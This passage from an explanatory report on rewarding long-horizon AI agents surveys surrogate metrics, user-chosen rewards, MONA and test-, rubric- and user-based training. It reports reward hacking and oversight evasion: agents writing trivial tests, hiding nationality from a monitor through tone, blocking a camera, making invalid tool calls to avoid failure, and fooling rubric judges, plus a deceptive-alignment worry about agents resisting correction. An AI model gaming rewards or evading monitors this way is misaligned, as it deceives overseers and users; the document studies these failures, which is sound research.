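Training can also spread good behavior. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at OpenAI that replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with difficult conversations in areas such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good reply, based on one of 15 traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution about serious risks. A comparison model received the same amount of training, all on the usual data.

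The first model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations of alignment, safety and health, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30, and there was a significant decline on 3. The model did better on 14 of the 16 evaluations based on real users' data, but the average gain on these was only 3.6 points.

In a stricter test, all of the new data came from health conversations. The resulting model did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On a test of cheating at impossible coding tasks, where a higher score means less cheating, it scored 0.40 and the comparison model scored 0.14. Its improvement on a general test of misalignment, from 0.84 to 0.88, could easily be due to chance.

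Jagadeesh and colleagues also kept the new conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. This produced no significant improvement on any of the ten evaluations, while rewarding the traits improved seven, so the benefit came from the reward and not the conversations. This is good evidence that what a trainer rewards can matter well beyond the training tasks.

Some of the gain may come from caution. The model trained on the traits refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, while the comparison model refused 13.2%. Its refusals in everyday chats also rose, from 1.5% to 2.7%. But when neither model refused, the model trained on the traits still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

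The good behavior also seemed to last. When Jagadeesh and colleagues later trained the model to give bad medical advice, its score on the general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model without the reinforcement learning. But they didn't repeat this test with the original comparison model, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

These results make it hard to recommend either narrow or broad outcomes based on the goals they produce. The rewards applied to replies in conversations, not to distant results, and they covered honesty and other people's interests, which neither the number of tests passed nor monthly profit measures. An owner could reward honesty and consideration for others alongside either kind of outcome.

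### Varying only the reward's breadth

None of these experiments isolates the effect of breadth. Jose and Stastny varied whether the agent could cheat and what the prompt said about cheating, while Jagadeesh and colleagues varied which qualities of a reply earned reward. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) varied the horizon by training web-browsing agents with limits of 5, 10 or 20 steps. Agents trained with a short limit often stopped too early in tests, even when they had time to continue. Longer limits made learning slower and noisier but helped on complex websites. The training horizon can therefore affect later behavior, but stopping early may be only a habit. The study also measured task performance, not the agents' goals.

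In a better test, researchers could train copies of one model in a simulated shop, using the same full-year episodes and the same measure, the shop's net assets. They would credit each action with the change in net assets over the following month for some copies, and over the rest of the year for others. A separate comparison could keep the time horizon the same and vary the coverage, by rewarding either the margin on the orders the agent handles or the shop's total profit.

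The researchers would then need to test whether the copies with longer horizons sought more resources, resisted replacement or hid their aims more often. They would have to compare agents of similar skill, because noisier rewards might produce agents that seem harmless only because they plan badly. They would also need to run the tests outside the shop. An agent that asks for a bigger budget in a shop may have learned only that bigger budgets raise profit, but one that also does so when managing a library's calendar has probably learned something more general.

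## Can a forecast replace a distant outcome?

The number of customers who stay for a year is a good guide to the hypothetical shop's future, but it is known too late to be much use as a reward. The owner could instead predict that number now and base the agent's reward on the prediction.

A prediction of the distant outcome could come from a statistical model, from measurements that a user picks and adjusts, or from a person's judgement of each action. Training on the prediction avoids waiting for the outcome, but the agent can earn reward by raising the prediction without improving the outcome.

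### Early measurements in place of late ones

A *surrogate* is an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome, as tumor size stands in for survival in some cancer studies. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction. An analyst takes old records that include both the early measurements and the eventual outcome, and works out how to predict one from the other. The analyst then runs an experiment on a new policy, collects only the early measurements, and compares the predicted outcomes of the two groups. The prediction is the *surrogate index*:

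index = E[Y | S, X]

Y is the long-run outcome, S is the set of early measurements, and X is what the analyst knew about each person beforehand. The index is the average Y among people with the same S and X.

Athey and colleagues applied this to a job-training experiment in California that had nine years of results. Employment rates from the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the program's long-term effect on average employment, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of the estimate from all nine years. Matching that precision with the nine-year results would have required about 2.4 times as many participants. The early estimate is more precise because it leaves out the luck people have after the early measurements.

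The key assumption is that the early measurements capture the policy's whole effect on Y. Once an analyst knows S and X, knowing which policy a person received should not improve the prediction of Y. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) explains that the method also requires a fair comparison between the groups in the experiment, and that early measurements must relate to outcomes in the same way in the old records and the new experiment.

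An agent can easily break the key assumption. Suppose 30% of the shop's new customers order again within 30 days. In past records, such customers earn the shop an average of $60 each over the year, and the rest earn it an average of $20. The owner uses these averages as the index and rewards the agent on day 30 for each customer's predicted value over the year.

| Policy | Customers who reorder by day 30 | Predicted value per customer | Actual value per customer |
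|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 30% | $32.00 | $32.00 |
| More helpful answers | 40% | $36.00 | $36.00 |
| $3 vouchers that expire on day 30 | 70% | $48.00 | $29.90 |

More helpful answers turn some ordinary customers into loyal ones, so the prediction is right. The vouchers only persuade ordinary customers to buy in the first month what they would have bought later. Those customers still earn the shop $20 over the year, so the shop loses what it spends on the vouchers. Training on the index would favor the vouchers anyway.

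The prediction fails because customers used to place both early and later orders because they liked the shop, and a voucher can produce an early order from someone who doesn't. Some effects also don't show up in the early measurements at all. If the agent exaggerates how long a kettle lasts, the customer may be happy for the first month and angry when it breaks in the sixth month.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) distinguishes these two problems. Adding more early measurements makes it less likely that an effect will bypass them all. But even if the whole effect passes through the measurements, they can mislead when something hidden influences both them and the outcome. An experiment can then show short-term engagement rising while long-term retention falls, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*.

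### What online platforms have learned

Online platforms have a lot of experience with surrogates, because the large ones test more than 10,000 changes a year and can't run every test for months. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. Most thought changes rarely have a good effect early on and a bad one later, or the reverse. They also said the simplest surrogate, the early value of the long-run measure itself, is often hard to improve on.

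*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested this simple surrogate at Netflix. Conclusions based on 14 days of data agreed with the results at 63 days about 95% of the time. That figure makes the surrogate look better than it is if many of the changes had no detectable effect. The early data identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that looked clearly good at 63 days.

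The early value of a long-run measure often misses real improvements because it hardly moves. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2023) evaluates 70 candidate replacements using more than 300 past experiments on a large recommendation system, where the long-run goal was the number of daily users. A measure's *sensitivity* is the share of experiments in which it changed by more than chance would explain. Its agreement with the goal is the correlation, across experiments, between its early change and the later change in daily users.

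Measures with higher sensitivity tended to have lower agreement. The early number of daily users had the best agreement and the worst sensitivity. This is roughly the choice between noise and distortion again.

Zito and colleagues built each proxy as a weighted average of several measures:

proxy = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + w_M X_M

Zito and colleagues looked for weights where any further gain in sensitivity would reduce agreement with the long-run number, and vice versa. Over the next six months, they tried one of these proxies on more than 500 related experiments. It was 8.5 times as sensitive as the early number of daily users. When the long-run number changed significantly, the proxy detected the change 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for the early number. The proxy never showed a change in the wrong direction in these experiments, and the researchers say it does so in fewer than 1%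 of experiments overall.

The improvement is impressive, but "long-run" here meant the last week of a 30-day experiment. An owner who cares about next year would need much longer tests to find a proxy like this.

Training on early measures can also work. Zito and colleagues built several measures that correlated with the goal into their machine-learning systems, and report that this led to launches that improved users' long-term experience. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index to learn a policy for targeting customers. After the first month, the index's estimates of the treatment's effect were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. Policies trained on raw revenue from the first one to six months did not do detectably better than the status quo, so the method of converting early results into a prediction mattered. Sigerson and colleagues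 add that the policy trained on the index and one trained on the true outcome gave similar results, although the comparison had little statistical power.

A policy that chooses whom to target has few ways to raise a forecast without improving the outcome itself, and engineers can test a new ranking system before they launch it. An agent that writes its own messages and invents its own offers has many more ways to do this. The problem can also arise without an AI agent, as in the experts' example of "metric gaming". A company might find that users who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, then send everyone a notification every 7 days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but it would no longer predict activity on day 60 in the same way.

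The experts also said reversals are more common for some kinds of change, including changes to content quality, changes to prices, and aggressive attempts to make money from game players. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer penalties for things like clickbait. Those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked trashy videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had more than recovered. In either experiment, an agent rewarded for results in the first few weeks would learn to favor the option that did worse later.

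So the rarity of reversals is only partly reassuring. Even if only 1% of policies raise the proxy while harming the outcome, training will favor them if they raise the proxy more than real improvements do. There is also less evidence on harmful changes, because platforms usually stop an experiment early when the results look obviously bad.

### Letting users choose the measurements

Silver and Sutton suggest that the user's goal should determine which measurements make up the reward. If someone asks an agent to improve their fitness, the reward could combine their heart rate, sleep and steps. If they want to learn Spanish, it could be their exam results. A neural network would calculate the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the world. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust which measurements it uses in response.

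In a simple version, the fitness reward might be:

reward = w₁ × sleep + w₂ × steps − w₃ × resting heart rate

Training adjusts the agent every day to increase this reward, while a slower process adjusts the weights to increase the user's satisfaction. If the user complains of exhaustion, for example, the slower process might raise w₁ and lower w₂. The slow, noisy feedback sets only three numbers, and the plentiful data from the user's watch trains the agent's whole policy. This is the most attractive part of the proposal. Silver and Sutton expect that a small amount of human data could support a large amount of independent learning.

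Sleep and steps are surrogates for fitness here, and the user's reports are supposed to correct them when they are misleading. This works only if the user notices the problem. An agent rewarded for Spanish exam results could steer the user towards easier exams, and the user might be very satisfied until they tried to speak Spanish in Spain. Silver and Sutton also acknowledge that one could view the user's feedback as the agent's overall objective. On that view, the proposal has the same weakness as training on a thumbs-up, because the agent could benefit from making users easier to satisfy.

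Steven Byrnes argues, more basically, that being able to choose between reward functions doesn't help if a very capable agent would do something terrible under every one of them. Such an agent could improve someone's heart rate, sleep and steps by forcing them to exercise. A penalty for signs of distress would give it a reason to stop the person from showing any.

Silver and Sutton's main answer to this kind of worry is that people can correct a bad reward by trial and error. They suggest that if an AI system were told to make paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. People already revise the goals they set for each other in this way, though Silver and Sutton admit that trial and error doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

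Byrnes expects trial and error to keep working for a while, since developers will fix the misbehavior they notice. He thinks it will fail once an agent plans well enough to treat correction as an obstacle, as in deceptive alignment. Limiting the reward to the next hour might prevent this, but would give up the long-term planning that makes the proposal appealing.

This objection is convincing about a system that can outwit its developers, but it doesn't show that today's fitness agent would be dangerous. Silver and Sutton also suggest that the time needed for real-world experience may slow AI's self-improvement, but the same delay would make people slower to discover that a reward was wrong.

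### Why is long-run well-being hard to reward?

Fitness is a relatively easy case, because a watch can measure much of it. Anderson and colleagues consider agents that advise people on relationships, habits and difficult decisions. The results that matter may appear weeks after a conversation, and companies rarely find out about them. People also get used to improvements, so feeling better today may not lead to lasting well-being. The people who train these agents therefore use what they can measure immediately. Companies that charge for usage have another reason to do this, because some users would be better off talking to the agent less.

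One example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a good answer the first time. After weeks of similar answers, the user may have avoided looking honestly at the situation, even though no single reply deserved a bad score.

Anderson and colleagues describe three training signals that could help. The easiest to collect is a score for each reply, based on qualities that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty or consider another person's perspective. Researchers would first have to check that these qualities lead to better outcomes in this setting. The hardest to collect is a comparison of whole conversations by how they turned out, such as by how much the users regretted them. This avoids having to work out how much each reply contributed, but someone has to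 collect the outcomes over time.

A model that predicts the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation falls between these options in cost. The trainer can reward each reply for the change in the prediction. If the predicted chance that the user will be glad of the conversation goes from 50% to 60% after one reply and then to 45% after the next, the replies earn 0.10 and −0.15.

Anderson and colleagues note that, done properly, this kind of reward provides more frequent feedback without changing which policy is best. That guarantee applies when the trainer adds the predictions to a reward for the real outcome in a way that makes them cancel out by the end. If the trainer never collects the real outcome, the prediction replaces it, and the best policy is whichever one ends with the highest prediction. Anderson and colleagues also stress that the method helps with credit assignment but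 can't be used to decide what a good outcome is.

Critics could say that follow-up surveys are too noisy for training and would encourage companies to monitor people's lives. Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is difficult, and propose collecting only a little data from people who opt in. They add that the current alternative, training on engagement, also shapes people's lives and gets less scrutiny. That is a fair point, but people who opt in and answer a survey a month later may differ from those who don't, so an agent could learn to serve the people who reply.

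### Judging the work instead of the result

A trainer can also judge an agent's work directly. Stuhlmüller and Byun argued for this kind of process supervision in a 2022 essay for Ought, an organization that worked on AI for research and reasoning. They pointed out that engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed.

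One of their examples is an AI system that advises a business. A trainer who supervised outcomes would reward its advice on trades, product launches and hiring according to the returns. A trainer who supervised the process would instead teach it to make decisions that look good in advance to a person who examines them with AI tools. A trainer can also combine the two methods by using a statistical prediction of long-run results to choose between decisions that look equally good to people.

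Stuhlmüller and Byun give two main reasons to prefer process supervision. It can work when the outcome is decades away, as with the long-term effects of a vaccine or a policy. It also gives an agent no outcome measure to game. The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because a supervisor's judgement is also a measure, and an agent can learn to make bad work look good. The method also requires someone to break a long task into parts that people can judge separately. (The theorems comparing step-by-step and final scores assume that the step scores are available and don't address how to produce them.)

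Scoring every step doesn't by itself make an agent short-sighted. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the scores, so a later score can reinforce an earlier step, and the agent can learn to use one step to raise its score on the next.

### How MONA works

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to prevent this. They work at Google DeepMind, and MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The two kinds of training choose an action to maximize different things:

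- ordinary training: rₜ + expected value of (γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …)
- MONA: rₜ + Aₜ

Here rₜ is the immediate reward for the action at step t, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. Aₜ is an overseer's approval of the action, which reflects how useful the overseer expects it to be later. The overseer gives this approval without seeing what the action led to. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance.

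For example, the shop's agent might write a checklist for a good reply and then write the reply. The owner scores the checklist, and a grader uses it to score the reply.

| Checklist | Owner's score for the checklist | Grader's score for the reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Vague | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Ordinary training favors the vague checklist because the reply can then easily get a high score. MONA trains the first step only on the owner's score, so it favors the thorough checklist. This works even if the owner doesn't notice the trick.

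Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three simple environments. They gave the same scores to agents trained with MONA and agents trained in the ordinary way, varying only whether later scores could train earlier steps. Two of the environments used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model and had two steps.

In the programming environment, the agent wrote ten tests for a problem and then a program to pass them. A language model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score depended on the share of those tests it passed, and it counted ten times as much as the tests' score. Over ten training runs with each method, ordinary training taught the agent to write correct but trivial tests, then programs that passed them without solving the problem. Agents trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality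 tests. The researchers had told the model to be a bad programmer so that it would have room to improve, and they believe this affected its learning in subtle ways.

In the loan environment, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

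Ordinary training produced scores that should have been impossible without using nationality, although the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. The agent had learned to convey nationality through tone. It wrote a favorable summary for a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, and a much more doubtful one for an otherwise identical English teacher. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, this agent's performance fell sharply. Agents trained with MONA weren't affected and scored about as well as possible without using nationality. The researchers trained five agents with each method.

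The third environment was a small grid in which an agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for every other move. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The agent could score with both boxes by first blocking the camera with one of them, and the second point made up for the penalty on nearly 100 extra moves. Agents trained with a long horizon learned to block the camera, but the agent trained with MONA didn't. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent trained with MONA completed the task less consistently. But even with very noisy approval, they could find a horizon long enough for the agent to complete the task and short enough for it to avoid blocking the camera.

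These are good demonstrations of the mechanism, but the researchers designed each environment around a trick that takes more than one step. MONA doesn't prevent tricks that fit into a single step. In the programming environment, for example, the agent could still write a program that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. MONA also wouldn't prevent an agent from flattering a user in a single reply. A trainer therefore has to choose steps small enough for people to judge well.

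The approval also has to be based on a forecast. In another version of the loan environment, the researchers based approval of each summary on the decision a fixed model then made from it. The agent learned to cheat again by signaling nationality to that model.

A better forecaster can even make oversight worse. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an overseer who sets up a prediction market on the agent's results. Traders might spot the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score, and lead the overseer to approve the trick without understanding it. The overseer needs to know whether the work is good, and an accurate prediction of its score doesn't establish that.

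### What MONA gives up

Training with MONA can produce a better agent than imitating people does. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each action, an agent trained perfectly with MONA scores at least as well as the expert. If the approval reflects how well the best possible policy would do, the agent learns a best possible policy. But no real overseer is likely to be that accurate.

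MONA's main drawback is that an agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognize. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move, Move 37, that top players took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have given it low approval. Silver and Sutton's objection to human raters also applies here. Farquhar and colleagues worry that, outside games with clear rules, people can't tell whether such a strategy is brilliant or exploits a flaw in the reward. They didn't recommend MONA for 2025 systems, because they expected developers to be able to detect and fix most reward hacking for the time being.

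Byrnes accepts that this kind of training avoids rewarding an agent for gaining real-world power, but he thinks it has a very serious drawback. He imagines an agent designing an airplane that proposes emailing a bolt supplier to ask at what temperature it tempers its steel. The question could be vital or a waste of time. To tell it apart from thousands of plausible but useless proposals, the overseer would need to know the project almost as well as the agent does, which might mean redoing much of the work. Byrnes thinks overseers would find it especially hard to judge actions meant mainly to gather information.

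He also doubts that MONA would stop an agent from developing long-range goals. To predict what an overseer will approve, the agent has to learn what the overseer expects to happen in the future, and it might develop goals about that future itself.

Farquhar and colleagues partly address the problem of the overseer's limited knowledge. Judging a plan is usually easier than coming up with one, and the agent can explain its reasons, though they admit that explanations may also make it easier for the agent to mislead the overseer. During training, overseers can also spend longer on each judgment and even commission research. A trainer can also count rewards from the next few steps, which should make the agent more capable but gives it more opportunity to game the reward.

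How much performance an agent loses under MONA probably varies a lot between tasks. The shop owner can usually tell whether a reply to a customer is honest and helpful, so the agent would lose little by depending on the owner's approval. It would lose more when setting prices, because the owner's guesses about prices may be poor and the sales figures would soon show which prices work.

### Will competition bring back end results?

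Competitors may not accept these drawbacks. Stuhlmüller and Byun call training on outcomes an "attractor". A developer can start with a system whose parts all have clear roles, measure its overall results, and then adjust every part to improve them. The system will nearly always do better on that measure, but people will no longer understand what each part does. Computer vision and language processing both made this change. Byrnes's argument supports the same conclusion, because a company that approved every step in advance could fall far behind one that trained its agents however it liked.

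Stuhlmüller and Byun hope that process supervision could also sustain itself. One part of a system could review proposed changes and reject any that made the system harder to understand. They admit that this mechanism is less robust than the tendency towards outcome supervision. The review also depends on developers keeping the reviewer in place while their rivals benefit from not having one.

Competitive pressure to train on end results should be weaker when those results are slow or expensive to collect. A trading firm can train on results that arrive within minutes, but a developer can't wait 30 years to train an agent that advises on pensions. It might instead train the pensions agent on something quick, such as whether clients follow its advice. Competition could therefore push developers towards bad surrogates as well as real outcomes. Laws or a few serious failures could counter that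 pressure, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest using MONA sooner when even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

### Who can manipulate each forecast?

| Forecast | What it depends on | Who can manipulate it | What reveals a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate index | Early measurements that carry the whole effect | The agent, by changing what customers do early on; staff who want a change to look good | The real outcome, when it arrives |
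| Signals adjusted by a user | A user who notices problems and reports them | The agent, by influencing the signals or the user | The user's complaints |
| An overseer's approval | An overseer who can follow the work and predict its effects | The agent, by making an action look good; the overseer, through carelessness or self-interest | A later review, if anyone carries one out |

An agent trained on a surrogate index can spend the whole 30 days influencing customers before the owner measures anything. With MONA, Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent has an incentive to influence its present situation and the approval for its present action, but no incentive to influence later steps. It may try to persuade the overseer today, but it gains nothing by making the overseer easier to persuade next week. (Path-specific objectives, by comparison, remove only the incentives that a designer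 has identified.)

One advantage of an index is that an analyst can compare its predictions with what happened. Checking an overseer's judgement against real results is also useful, but if those results are used to adjust the overseer's approval, the agent can again earn reward for tricks the overseer doesn't understand.

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment", and say that even a few can be very valuable for testing a surrogate. But these experiments can be too large for a small business. Suppose 40% of the shop's customers normally stay for a year, and the owner wants to know whether an agent trained on the index has reduced this to 38%. By the same standard as the earlier profit calculation, the owner would need about 9,400 customers in each group and would have to wait a year. A large platform could easily do this, but if the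 agent had kept training during that year, the result would apply to a policy the agent no longer used.

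## How are long-horizon agents rewarded now, and can the two kinds of outcome be combined?

Most developers can't wait a year for a result or pay people to approve every step. The rewards they have described recently mostly come from events that happen within hours, such as tests passing, a language model judging the finished work, users responding, or people clicking on an advertisement.

### An agent rewarded for passing tests

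Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, trained an agent to work in a Linux terminal. In a typical task, it searches hundreds of versions of a program for the change that introduced a bug, repairs the bug and shows that the repair works. An attempt can take more than 300 turns. A program then runs the task's tests, and the reward is:

reward = number of tests passed / 20

An earlier run that rewarded only complete success never caught up with a model trained to imitate good attempts. The later run differed in other ways too, but its partial credit probably helped. In the earlier run, most attempts at hard tasks scored zero, so the agent learned nothing from partly completing them.

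The trainers divided the number of tests passed by 20 for every task, although at least half of the tasks have four tests or fewer. Passing 10 of 20 tests on a hard task therefore earns 0.5, while passing all four on an easier one earns 0.2. The task designers gave harder tasks more tests and meant each test to represent a similar amount of work. A fixed denominator also keeps each attempt's reward independent of the others, whereas dividing by the highest number of passes in each batch would have let one extreme attempt change the reward for all the rest.

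The formula has no bonus for finishing the task. An attempt that passes 19 of 20 tests earns 95% of the full reward, even if the failed test checked for lost data. An earlier version gave a reward of 1 for complete success and at most 0.4 for anything less, which would have made finishing matter more.

The team's main defense against cheating was its choice of tasks. A language model audited each task and rejected it if it had a shortcut or if its tests leaked, required something the instructions didn't mention, or were too weak to show that the agent had met the goal. In one round, the model accepted 5,902 tasks, rejected 5,847 and classed 3,251 as borderline. The team then repaired the instructions of 6,875 tasks and audited them again. So even a reward as narrow as passing tests took a lot of judgement to set up.

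Counting passed tests also encourages an agent to keep going, because each additional pass increases the reward and extra turns don't reduce it. In experiments with a smaller model, attempts kept getting longer, and one type of length penalty failed to stop this. In the main run, which had no penalty, attempts doubled from about 10 turns to about 21 and then leveled off. In later tests, though, the trained agent averaged 94 turns, three times as many as the model it started from. On six tasks that it failed, it took between 164 and 473 turns, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took between 6 and 40.

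Long attempts can result from a memory fault rather than bad behavior. In one run, a fault in how the agent summarized its history made it repeat finished work, and the average attempt grew from 22 turns to 30. A length penalty would have lowered the agent's reward for the repeated work without fixing its memory.

The agent's own actions cause most of the variation in its score, but it has too much control over that score because the tests run inside its sandbox and nothing checks whether it has tampered with them. Delay is a problem even here. To save time, the trainers launched 560 attempts at once, used the first 512 to finish and canceled the rest, which tended to be attempts at the hardest tasks.

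Training raised the share of tasks solved from 49.4% to 64.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 terminal tasks, and from 28.3% to 38.0% on a harder set of 100 tasks. It is less clear how much the task audit contributed. After 70 steps with the same type of reward and about 37,000 unaudited tasks, the agent solved 59.9% of Terminal-Bench, compared with 61.8% for the main run at the same step. The difference is about two tasks, although the audit may have prevented cheating that a benchmark score wouldn't show.

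### Scoring finished work against a rubric

An agent that writes research reports has no tests to pass. Developers can instead use a *rubric*, a list of criteria for good work. A language model judges whether the work meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

Here sₖ is 1 if the work meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't, and wₖ is the criterion's weight. A rubric can cover much more than a set of tests. The agent produces everything the judge reads, so little of the variation in the score comes from outside the agent's work. But the agent can also influence the judge.

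In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train an agent that searches the web and writes long answers with citations. A language model wrote criteria for each question and added more during training by comparing the agent's attempts. The new criteria could penalize tricks as they appeared, such as copying sources word for word to score higher on citation accuracy. The agent's average score on four benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 65.6.

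Training on a rubric can work better than training on tests, even when the trainer's goal is to pass those tests. In *DRACO*, Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 90 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps. The untrained agent completed 69.4% of a separate set of tasks. Training on whether all the tests passed raised this to 80.0%, and training on a rubric, without using the tests, raised it to 85.3%. The rubric gave credit for partial success, and the method assigned more of that credit to the turns the judge cited.

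A run with random rewards reached 74.0%, so some of the improvement may have had little to do with what the reward measured. Gandhi and colleagues didn't measure how much results vary between training runs, which makes the smaller differences uncertain. With a fixed rubric, the agent met about 95% of the criteria within 25 steps, so its score soon stopped distinguishing good attempts from bad ones. The full method wrote new criteria during training and kept only those that at least one attempt had failed.

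Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied how models exploit rubrics when giving single answers to medical and science questions, rather than completing long tasks. When the training judge was weak, the model increasingly learned to satisfy the judge without meeting the criteria. Early in the medical run, three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of the credit the model had newly earned, and by the end they rejected 65%. The training judge's most common mistake was to accept an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion.

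A stronger training judge reduced this to between 15% and 21%, but it couldn't correct the separate problem of flaws in the rubric itself. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges rating without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

### Learning from what users do

Cursor trains two of its products on the responses of people using them. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept or ignore. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

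0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore earns the most reward by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. A reward that only counted accepted suggestions would have encouraged it to interrupt constantly. After training, the model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, that is about 1% more accepted suggestions, so the main benefit was fewer interruptions.

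Cursor's Composer is an agent for longer coding tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe turning users' responses into rewards and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. Users' habits and moods vary, so the signal is noisy and each update needs a large batch of interactions. In a comparative test with real users, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users were 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied reply.

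Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. The developers had been discarding attempts with invalid tool calls, so the agent learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail the task. They fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. The agent also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

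Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users but is also more likely to be caught, because people trying to finish their work will complain. This is convincing for a broken tool call, but less so for problems that users don't notice or even like, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o's sycophancy. Most of Composer's feedback also arrives within an hour, which is too early to reflect a bug that appears a month later.

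### Learning from clicks

Meta has used results from a real market to train a language model to rewrite advertisers' text so that more people would click (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*). Jiang and colleagues say purchases are closer to the real goal, but too rare and noisy to train on.

Whether someone clicks on an ad depends on the product, the picture and the choice of audience as well as the text. Jiang and colleagues therefore used past cases in which an advertiser had tried several texts without changing anything else in the ad. They trained a model to predict which text in each pair had got more clicks, then used its predictions as the reward. Like a difference reward, this removes much of the variation caused by other factors. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025)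 similarly aims to increase the click rate relative to a text written by a person.

The model tended to write texts that were too long, so Jiang and colleagues added a penalty for length. They then ran a ten-week experiment with 34,849 advertisers. The click rate was about 3.3% with the trained model and 3.1% with a model that imitated good ads, a relative increase of 6.7%. Even with that many advertisers, the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from under 1% to about 13%.

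The experiment measured clicks, which were also the basis of the training reward, so it can't show whether the extra clicks led to purchases or whether the new texts were more misleading. Advertisers had to approve each text before it ran, which may have kept some bad ones from running.

In these examples, the tasks get shorter as the rewards come closer to real commercial results. The terminal agent worked for hundreds of turns but was scored by tests, while Meta used market data to train a model that wrote one short text at a time. None of these developers trained an agent on what a long piece of work was eventually worth.

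### Adding the measures together

The simplest combination is a weighted sum. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes training research agents on this reward:

reward = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × use of search

The reward in *RELATE* (2026), a method for writing advertisements, combines the rate at which people buy or sign up with the quality and diversity of the text. A weighted sum stops an agent from ignoring any of the measures, but it lets the agent offset a bad result on one with good results on others. Under the research reward, a report can score 0.5 for its format, citations and searches without meeting any of the rubric's criteria.

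The economists' model of the shop assistant, who answers questions and checks products, shows what a good mixture of narrow and broad measures can achieve. At k = 2, paying the assistant only on the narrow measure (questions answered) or only on the broad one produced a surplus of 0.5.

Suppose the owner puts a weight of 2/3 on the narrow measure and 1/3 on the broad one. An answered question counts towards both measures, so the assistant earns 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 for it and does one unit of that work. Checking products earns only 1/3, so the assistant does a third of a unit of checking. The value is 1.33, the effort costs 0.56 and the risk premium is 0.11, which leaves a surplus of 0.67. The mixture does better because the owner can use the narrow measure to reward questions without noise, and so needs the broad measure only to encourage checking.

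If the assistant can also split tickets, the narrow measure is less useful, and the best weights change to 2/7 on the narrow measure and 3/7 on the broad one.

| Reward at k = 2 | Surplus without ticket-splitting | Surplus with ticket-splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow measure alone, best bonus | 0.50 | 0.25 |
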